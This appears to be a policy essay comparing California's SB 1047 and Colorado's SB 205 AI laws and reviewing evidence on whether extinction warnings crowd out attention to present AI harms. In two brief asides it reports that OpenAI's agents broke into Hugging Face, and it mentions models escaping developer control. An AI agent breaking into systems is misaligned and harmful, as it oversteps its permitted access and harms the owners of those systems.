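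In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote that people should shun such apps and xAI's Grok, but he called the law "ridiculously overbroad".

xAI claimed in its case against Colorado's AI law that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). If courts accepted that claim, developers could challenge many rules about how they build models as restrictions on speech. Colorado replaced the law before a judge ruled on the claim.

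### Vetoes and amendments

Critics have also won vetoes and narrower laws in the states. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 in March 2025, citing the burden on small firms and the laws that already protected consumers. Texas legislators abandoned a broad bill that would have required impact assessments. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed that June bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. In California, Newsom's veto of SB 7 led to a union bill with a narrower notice rule, which he signed.

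These changes did not need federal preemption, which suggests that a specific complaint about a bill's scope can succeed in a state legislature. But critics had to fight each bill separately, and the outcomes differ, which supporters of a single national rule dislike.

### Who objects, and who pays them

Ball thinks industry money helped spread the laws he opposes. He traces the state bills partly to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with funding from nearly all the large technology companies. Almost every legislator on the steering committee of its AI working group had introduced such a bill, and some publicly thanked its staff. The forum denies any involvement in the bills, and Ball doesn't claim that its funders support them.

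The objections also predate the present AI lobby. Chilson, now at the Abundance Institute, published his paper four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost three years before Leading the Future began. This timing doesn't make any think tank independent of its donors, and the policy groups that want a light national framework usually side with the industry. Critics are easier to trust when they sometimes oppose what AI companies want. The civil-liberties group EFF opposes the NO FAKES Act, which Google and OpenAI support, and Masnick defended a legal argument made by a company he plainly dislikes.

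The Alliance for the Future, founded in Washington in 2024 as a 501(c)(4), tried to turn these objections into a political movement. It promised to be the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders". Its manifesto warned that activists with billions of dollars behind them wanted to "strangle AI in its crib". It argued that the law should ban harmful acts such as fraud whatever the tool, just as police pursue email scammers rather than the inventor of email. It also defended open-source models and opposed licensing, which it said would let established companies shut out new ones.

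The alliance's leaders had their own business interests in AI. Its chairman, Perry Metzger, runs an AI startup. Another board member, Guillaume Verdon, heads the AI hardware company Extropic and helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Both companies were small, which fits the manifesto's hostility to incumbents. Because the alliance was a 501(c)(4), outsiders can't easily tell who else funded it. Its first executive director, Brian Chau, has since left, according to the alliance's website.

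The manifesto's point about money was reasonable in early 2024, when philanthropists worried about catastrophe had already funded policy research and fellowships for years. Two years later, the industry had well-funded groups of its own, such as Leading the Future.

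## Two state bills compared: California's SB 1047 and Colorado's SB 205

In 2024 the California and Colorado legislatures each passed a broad AI bill. California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass casualties from the most powerful models. Existential-risk organisations and the AI industry fought over it nationally, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's SB 205 covered ordinary business software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It drew far less national attention, and Governor Jared Polis signed it.

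The dates make it unlikely that the argument about catastrophe drew attention away from complaints about the Colorado bill and so allowed a law many critics consider excessive to pass. The bills' later histories were also more alike than "vetoed" and "signed" suggest.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) sponsored it, which in California means they helped draft and promote it.

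*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model at the time. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

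Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have to check who their customers were. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

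The legislature's staff analysis of SB 1047 quotes two public warnings from 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. It opens with a newer letter from AI company employees that mentions human extinction, and it describes the bill's requirements as "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

By June, 39 organisations had registered support for SB 1047 and 19 had registered opposition. Most supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies, but they also included the state's service workers' union. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and a trade group for suppliers of road barriers. No frontier developer appears on either list, but the trade associations could speak for them. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could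 Set a New Code of Conduct*.

### Amendments and the veto

Industry objections changed SB 1047 twice. In June the Chamber of Commerce attacked a clause that exempted developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber pointed out that developers could not know this until they had trained the model. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would have to carry out the assessments. The committee also narrowed the shutdown duty that had alarmed open-weight developers.

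The August amendments owed most to Anthropic. In July the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the new state regulator and sharply limited penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone. Wiener announced on 15 August that he had accepted several of its proposals. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's summaries of successive versions, shows some of the changes:

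- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, though it kept a small board.
- Developers would send the attorney general a statement of compliance, with no threat of a perjury charge if it was false.
- The bill banned the release of a model only if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable critical harm. The earlier text said "can".
- Yearly outside audits would start in 2026, two years sooner.

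Wiener also narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. He added a spending threshold for startups that modify other companies' models, which *Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, puts at $10 million of a company's own spending on computing.

Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. The amendments did not win over the rest of the industry. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* notes that most AI companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, had major reservations. The legislature passed the bill anyway at the end of August.

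Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

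Newsom's message suggests he would have preferred a law based on how people use AI, the approach Colorado had taken four months earlier. He also mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That gave him a strong economic reason for caution, though the message doesn't show how much it affected his decision.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around it. According to an Assembly committee analysis, an early version required outside audits from 2030 and defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Wiener later dropped the audits but lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50.

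Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. The law sets no standard for either document. According to the committee's later analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

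Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, observed that SB 53 does not require safety tests. The title of his article says that the law gave large technology companies exactly what they wanted. The fines support that view, since SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, whereas 10% of the cost of even the cheapest model covered by SB 1047 would have been around $10 million.

The industry's complaints about liability, mandatory tests and shutdowns therefore shaped SB 53, while Newsom's own main objection had little effect. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue test unrelated to how dangerous a model is. The only concession to his objection is that a state department may advise the legislature to change the scope.

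New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53's. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

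Hochul presented the shared wording as a common standard for two leading technology states. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws thus influenced the RAISE Act without any action by Congress.

### What SB 205 required

SB 205 placed duties on many more businesses than SB 1047 did. As Polis signed it, the law required developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

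A business that used such a system could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme, writing an impact assessment and reviewing the system every year. It also had to tell people when the system was a substantial factor in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human if technically feasible. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Separately, anyone whose AI system interacted with consumers had to tell them it was AI.

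SB 205 passed Colorado's legislature in 28 days, while SB 1047 spent almost seven months in California's. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 205 on 10 April 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by three votes to two two weeks later. The Senate passed it by 23 to 11 on 3 May, and the House passed it by 41 to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day.

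Lawmakers received some objections, from labor as well as business. The Business Software Alliance sent the Judiciary Committee's chair a letter on the day of the committee's vote. When the bill's House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, presented it to a House committee, the first witness against it came from the Colorado AFL-CIO.

In his 17 May signing letter, Polis said he was signing "with reservations" and warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, as Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024) reported in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, more than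 20 months after he signed it.

### Two years of delay

A legislative task force spent part of that time looking for changes everyone could accept. It reported in February 2025 without agreeing on a definition of "substantial factor", the phrase that decided which uses of AI the law covered. Businesses wanted a narrower test than the 2024 wording, since almost any advice is capable of altering a decision. Consumer and labour groups feared that a narrow test would let companies easily escape the law.

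Lawmakers failed to amend the law in the 2025 regular session, and Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. This time the disagreement was about liability. Rodriguez had negotiated a compromise that business, consumer, labour and education groups accepted, but he said "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He withdrew the liability clause too late to save the deal, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

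An Axios analysis of state records found 150 technology lobbyists working on the bill in Colorado, which has 100 legislators (cited in Bzdek, *The big winner of the special session?*, 2025). The legislature postponed the law by five months, to 30 June 2026 (Clark Hill, *Colorado's AI law delayed until June 2026*, 2025).

Polis then convened a working group that included technology companies, business associations, and progressive and labour organisations, ArcaMax reported. The group published a proposal on 17 March 2026, though its members said the text needed more work. On 27 April, in the lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing SB 205, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), although no court decided whether the law was constitutional.

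Four days later Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced SB 26-189 to replace it, and Polis signed the new bill on 14 May. Supporters of the 2024 law had little bargaining power left, with a court order in place and the start date six weeks away.

### The 2026 replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It removes most of the requirements businesses had to meet before using a system but keeps most of their obligations to people afterwards.

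| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Output capable of altering an important decision | Output that does affect the decision and is more than a trivial factor |
| Before use | Risk management programme and impact assessment | Public notice that the business uses such technology |
| After an unfavourable decision | Correction of data, and human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
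| Developers | Reasonable care against discrimination | Documents on intended uses, training data and known limits |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new text addresses several complaints from critics of broad AI laws. Advertising no longer counts as an important decision, so an employer isn't responsible for how a social media platform distributes its job advertisement. The law exempts ordinary spreadsheets. It applies only to listed fields, such as employment, lending and housing, so it doesn't cover a plumber's quotes. A developer is liable for discrimination only if a customer used its product as the developer intended or advertised, which largely protects the makers of general-purpose models.

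The employer who lets a chatbot pick 20 of 200 applicants would probably still be covered, because the new definition refers to ranking and constraining a decision. The law exempts general chatbots whose terms of use forbid such decisions, but not if someone intended the tool for that purpose, as this employer plainly did. The attorney general may issue rules with examples, which could settle cases like this one more cheaply than a lawsuit.

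The new law also exempts hospitals and other health-care providers in the state from most of its requirements, except when they make employment decisions. It would therefore largely not cover software that recommended less care for Black patients, though older anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post.

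EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements. It has a point, because although a rejected applicant can now ask for an explanation, no one has to check whether the software rejects a protected group more often than others. Critics of the original law got nearly everything they had asked for in Colorado, though it took two years.

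California's vetoed bill, by contrast, has a successor that companies have had to follow since January 2026. Colorado never enforced SB 205.

### Attention, lobbying and timing

No one seems to have published a count of press coverage of the two bills, and lobbying records don't allow a direct comparison. California's filings identify a bill only by its number, without the session, so a search can return lobbying on an older bill with the same number, as California Target Book warns. Colorado's records are better because they list each lobbyist's client, start date and position.

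Companies, civil-liberties groups and unions all wanted changes to Colorado's SB 205, but some had little time to lobby before it passed. According to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the alarm company ADT registered on 19 April to seek amendments, and the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch did so on 24 April. The teachers' union AFT Colorado registered on 6 May, two days before the final vote.

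Meanwhile, registered opposition to SB 1047 was still growing. A list from early spring 2024 has nine opponents, fewer than half the number in June. Pluribus News described the later "piling on" of opposition as a new chapter in the technology industry's lobbying in Sacramento. OpenAI's public opposition, Anthropic's amendments and the national argument over the veto all came between July and September, after Polis had signed SB 205, so they can't have distracted anyone from that bill before it became law.

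A weaker version of the crowding-out argument could still be true, since technology companies' lobbyists may already have been concentrating on California in April, where more of the industry is. But SB 205 would also apply to banks, hospitals and landlords, which had no stake in SB 1047. SB 205's passage in only 28 days is a simpler explanation for their absence.

### Other explanations for the difference

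The two governors had similar doubts about the bills. Polis signed SB 205 and asked legislators to fix it, while Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for a better bill. Polis's choice was easier because Colorado's law would not take effect for 20 months and few of the companies it would regulate threatened to leave. SB 1047 would have imposed its main costs on a handful of companies, several of them based in California.

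Mancur Olson's theory predicts that such a small group will organise early. The thousands of businesses covered by SB 205 each had less at stake, and much of the lobbying came when the start date was near. The bills' subjects may have mattered too. Legislators already understood discrimination law, and Colorado had rules on insurers' use of algorithms. The risk of a model escaping its developer's control was much less familiar to legislators in 2024.

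The comparison's most serious weakness is its choice of cases. California had its own algorithmic discrimination bill in 2024, AB 2930, which would have required yearly impact assessments from January 2026. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed it, including Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble. It never reached Governor Newsom. Similar bills in Connecticut and Virginia also failed. If the comparison used AB 2930 instead of SB 205, the catastrophe bill, SB 1047, would be the one that got further.

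AB 2930 is also a better test of crowding out, because it went through the same legislature in the same months as SB 1047. Critics of AB 2930 had no trouble being heard. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that analysed SB 1047, so that bill didn't keep her from working on discrimination. Her earlier version, AB 331, had died in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Newsom wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

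SB 1047 could still have taken lobbying time away from AB 2930, the discrimination bill, in ways these records don't show. TechEquity, an advocacy group that lobbied for AB 2930, led a coalition whose filing for early 2025 lists SB 1047 in the same entry as at least five other bills. A small group has few lobbyists, so working on one bill leaves them less time for others. The filing doesn't show how they divided their time.

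## Does attention to extinction risk push other concerns aside?

Critics have called extinction warnings a distraction since 2023, when the warnings first reached a wide audience. An editorial in *Nature* that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The complaint combines three claims that need different evidence. Extinction warnings might make the public care less about the harms AI already does. They might take up time that lawmakers would otherwise spend on those harms. Or the dispute between safety advocates and industry might get so much attention that people with narrower concerns, such as a hiring law that defines its terms too broadly, go unheard.

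### Fixed and growing schedules

Crowding out means that one concern gets less attention because another gets more. It depends partly on whether total attention can grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature holds 20 hearings on AI in a year, four on extinction and 16 on present harms. Experts then issue a series of warnings, and the next year the legislature holds eight hearings on extinction.

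| | Extinction | Present harms | Total | Present harms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| After, if the total is fixed | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| After, if the total grows | 8 | 24 | 32 | 75% |

If the total number of hearings is fixed, each extra hearing on extinction means one fewer on present harms. But if the total grows, present harms can get more hearings even as their share falls. A union could then complain about the smaller share, a safety group could point to the larger number, and both would be right. A useful count therefore has to report numbers as well as shares.

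Even then, warnings about extinction could have crowded out some hearings on present harms while the number rose. Without the warnings, the release of ChatGPT might have pushed the total to 32 hearings, with 28 on present harms. In that case, the warnings led to four fewer hearings on present harms than there would have been. To find out, a researcher would need several years of counts by topic and a comparison with a legislature that went through the same AI boom but heard fewer warnings. The researcher should also check what the extra AI hearings replaced. If committees made room by dropping hearings on farm credit, the warnings drew attention away from farmers rather than from people harmed by AI.

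Congress has room to hold more hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* counts 39 full-committee hearings by the House Agriculture Committee in 2015–2016 and three in 2019–2020. Time for votes is scarcer, and the House left early for its 2026 pre-election recess without voting on AI safeguards. Attention to extinction risk is therefore more likely to crowd out other concerns when finished bills compete for a vote than when committees choose subjects for hearings.

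### Ten thousand people and five headlines

The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

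Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

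In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, on a scale of one to five. That wording mixes two questions, so participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, both on a scale of one to ten. The third experiment used all of these measures. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

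| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
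| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will find some differences by chance.

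The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment, which repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it may have been due to chance, since the larger third experiment found a small rise on the same measure.

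Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the potential impact of both about the same. They seem to have seen extinction as a serious but less likely danger.

These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Months of coverage could have a different effect, and the experiments took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Participants could also rate both job losses and extinction as serious concerns, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The 2025 message test did force people to choose, and extinction did worse than jobs and children. Hoes herself was cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term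 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Surveys of the public also can't show how a committee chair or a foundation uses limited time and money.

### What the news covers

Newspapers, like legislatures, have limited room for competing concerns. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones.

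A second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined the dangers described in English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles, then sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

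Extinction should have ranked higher than that if it had taken over the news. But a ranking for the whole period can't show whether the other categories lost coverage after the warnings of spring 2023. The sample is also incomplete. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and many of the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online.

### Do international agendas leave out documented harms?

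Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that extinction warnings have distorted policy in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the risks and harms described into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. They argue that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process nevertheless gave priority to speculative catastrophes and defined safety in narrow technical terms, creating what they call a "visibility gap" between what AI does and what governments discuss.

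The review shows that researchers had documented a wide range of harms by 2023. It does not measure the gap, because it does not count how much of either international initiative dealt with which subject. The two initiatives may also be a poor guide to domestic laws.

A year later, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rejected the distraction claim. They rebuilt it as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

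- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that, if all this happens, the talk distracts from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from other concerns. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that better. AI executives have a prominent place in policy debates, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes, while Biden's executive order covered bias,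 fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models.

They also argue that attention to one risk doesn't always reduce attention to others, and cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it held steady or grew. They concede that the British summit emphasised existential risk, but compare it to climate summits, which discuss global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. They admit that there are some trade-offs, for example that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

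This is a good answer to the version of the claim in which extinction talk serves the industry's interests. But someone could reject all four effects and still believe that the warnings took time from other subjects at particular meetings. Laws on deepfakes show that present harms kept some attention, but not whether they would have received more without the warnings. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

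### What lawmakers discuss

Some legislators have made the distraction claim themselves. A House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

In the US Senate, warnings about extinction may have helped other concerns get attention. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the developments that led to its formation. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer said that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough and promised a series of "Insight Forums", whose subjects included copyright and the workforce, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). The forums gave musicians and unions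 an audience, but excitement about ChatGPT might have led to the forums anyway.

The reports Congress wrote next gave extinction little space of its own. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or using artificial intelligence* lists the eight themes of the Senate group's report, which include the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright. Judging by their names, only "safeguarding against AI risks" comes close to the subject. None of the 15 chapters in the House task force's report is about extinction or loss of control. Their subjects include civil rights, agriculture and small business.

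AI hearings seem to have moved towards present harms over 2023. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes a computer analysis of testimony from 28 hearings. Lawmakers began the year talking about a new federal agency for AI and ended it examining "specific harms and their remedies". Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour, and Republicans to raise China. Chamber of Progress speaks for technology companies, some of which wanted rules for particular uses instead of a new agency, so the finding suits its members.

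Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, blames the neglect of present harms on three ideas other than extinction risk: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it before China does. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including two about journalism and election deepfakes, and found that industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators took them up. She argues that the ideas made current harms seem worth accepting.

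None of the three is a warning about extinction, and the belief that nobody can stop AI worked against the people who gave such warnings. Senator Richard Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said "I don't think it's going to happen", comparing AI to a gold rush. If Leach is right, the industry's promises drew attention away from both safety advocates and civil-rights groups. But she read the hearings for their themes and did not measure how long anyone spent on each subject.

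The largest count by topic, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other texts on AI dated between January 2020 and January 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had classified each text by the risks it covered and whether it set out detailed measures against them.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
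|---|---|---|
| Loss or leak of private information | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The answer depends on which topic is used to represent extinction risk. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI with conflicting goals. But "dangerous capabilities", which include helping people to build weapons, appear in more documents than discrimination does. Jobs and the environment get as little attention as conflicting goals, so the least-covered subjects include concerns from both sides of the argument.

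Hung and colleagues count a bill that never got a vote the same as a major executive order, and they leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against job discrimination. The MIT team that classified the documents warns that the model it used tends to mark a text as covering a risk when the text only uses the language of governance. The main limitation for this question is that the count gives one total for six years. The documents are dated, so someone could split the count at May 2023 to see whether mentions of discrimination fell, rose or only became a smaller share of the total.

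*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, has a better design. It identifies 19,411 speeches that seem to be about AI, of which 5,317, or just over a quarter, concern work. It tracks work both as a share of speeches on AI and as a share of all substantive speeches. If the first share fell while the second rose, that would match the growing total in the invented example. Counting speeches about extinction in the same way over the same years would show whether the two subjects rose together.

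In September 2026, when warnings of extinction were louder than ever, the AI measure most likely to pass Congress was the one on electricity costs. This is the most direct evidence that extinction risk has not pushed other concerns aside there. But it covers only one month, and it is weak evidence of how offices decide what to work on, which happens in staff hours and private meetings. The fellows Politico found in Senate offices in 2023 could have shifted that work without changing the subject of any hearing.

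### Narrow objections to particular laws

Nobody seems to have measured whether the contest between safety advocates and industry hides narrower complaints about AI laws. The comparison of California's SB 1047 with Colorado's SB 205 found no sign that the fight over SB 1047 had hidden objections to SB 205. Critics of overreach have also testified to Congress and won changes to state bills, and the House task force gave federal preemption a chapter. But these are mostly objections that were heard, and any that nobody had time to write down would be missing from the record.

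A well-funded fight over a bill could either hurt or help scrutiny of its wording. A legislator worn down by industry advertising may suspect a lobbyist behind any complaint about a definition. But the funding also pays for people to read bills closely, as the California Chamber of Commerce did with SB 1047.

To test this, a study could have lawyers with no part in the dispute read each AI bill as introduced and list its problems, such as vague terms, duties that repeat existing law, and businesses that the bill covers by accident. Researchers would then check which of those problems came up in testimony, letters or press coverage, and which led to a change in the text. Because the lawyers would make their list first, it would include problems that nobody raised.

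The researchers would then need moments when the national contest suddenly intensified for reasons unrelated to the bills. The Hugging Face break-in is a good candidate because it became public while California's legislature was still working on that year's bills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committees discussed 40% of the listed problems in AI bills before the break-in and 25% afterwards, while the figure for other consumer bills in the same legislature fell from 40% to 35%. The end of a session could explain a five-point drop in both. The remaining ten-point drop for AI bills would be evidence that the contest had kept committees from discussing some of the problems. One state in one summer would have too few bills to be sure, so the study would need several states and several such events.

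An experiment with legislative staff could test the suspicion of lobbyists directly. Every participant would read the same one-page objection to a definition in a hiring bill, but half would first read an article about the fight between safety groups and AI companies. Researchers would then ask who had probably written the objection and whether it was worth showing to the legislator. If the staff who read the article were more likely to attribute the objection to a trade association and dismiss it, the fight would be having the effect that critics of overreach fear. The experiment could also vary the signature to see whether staff take the objection more seriously when it comes from a civil-liberties group.
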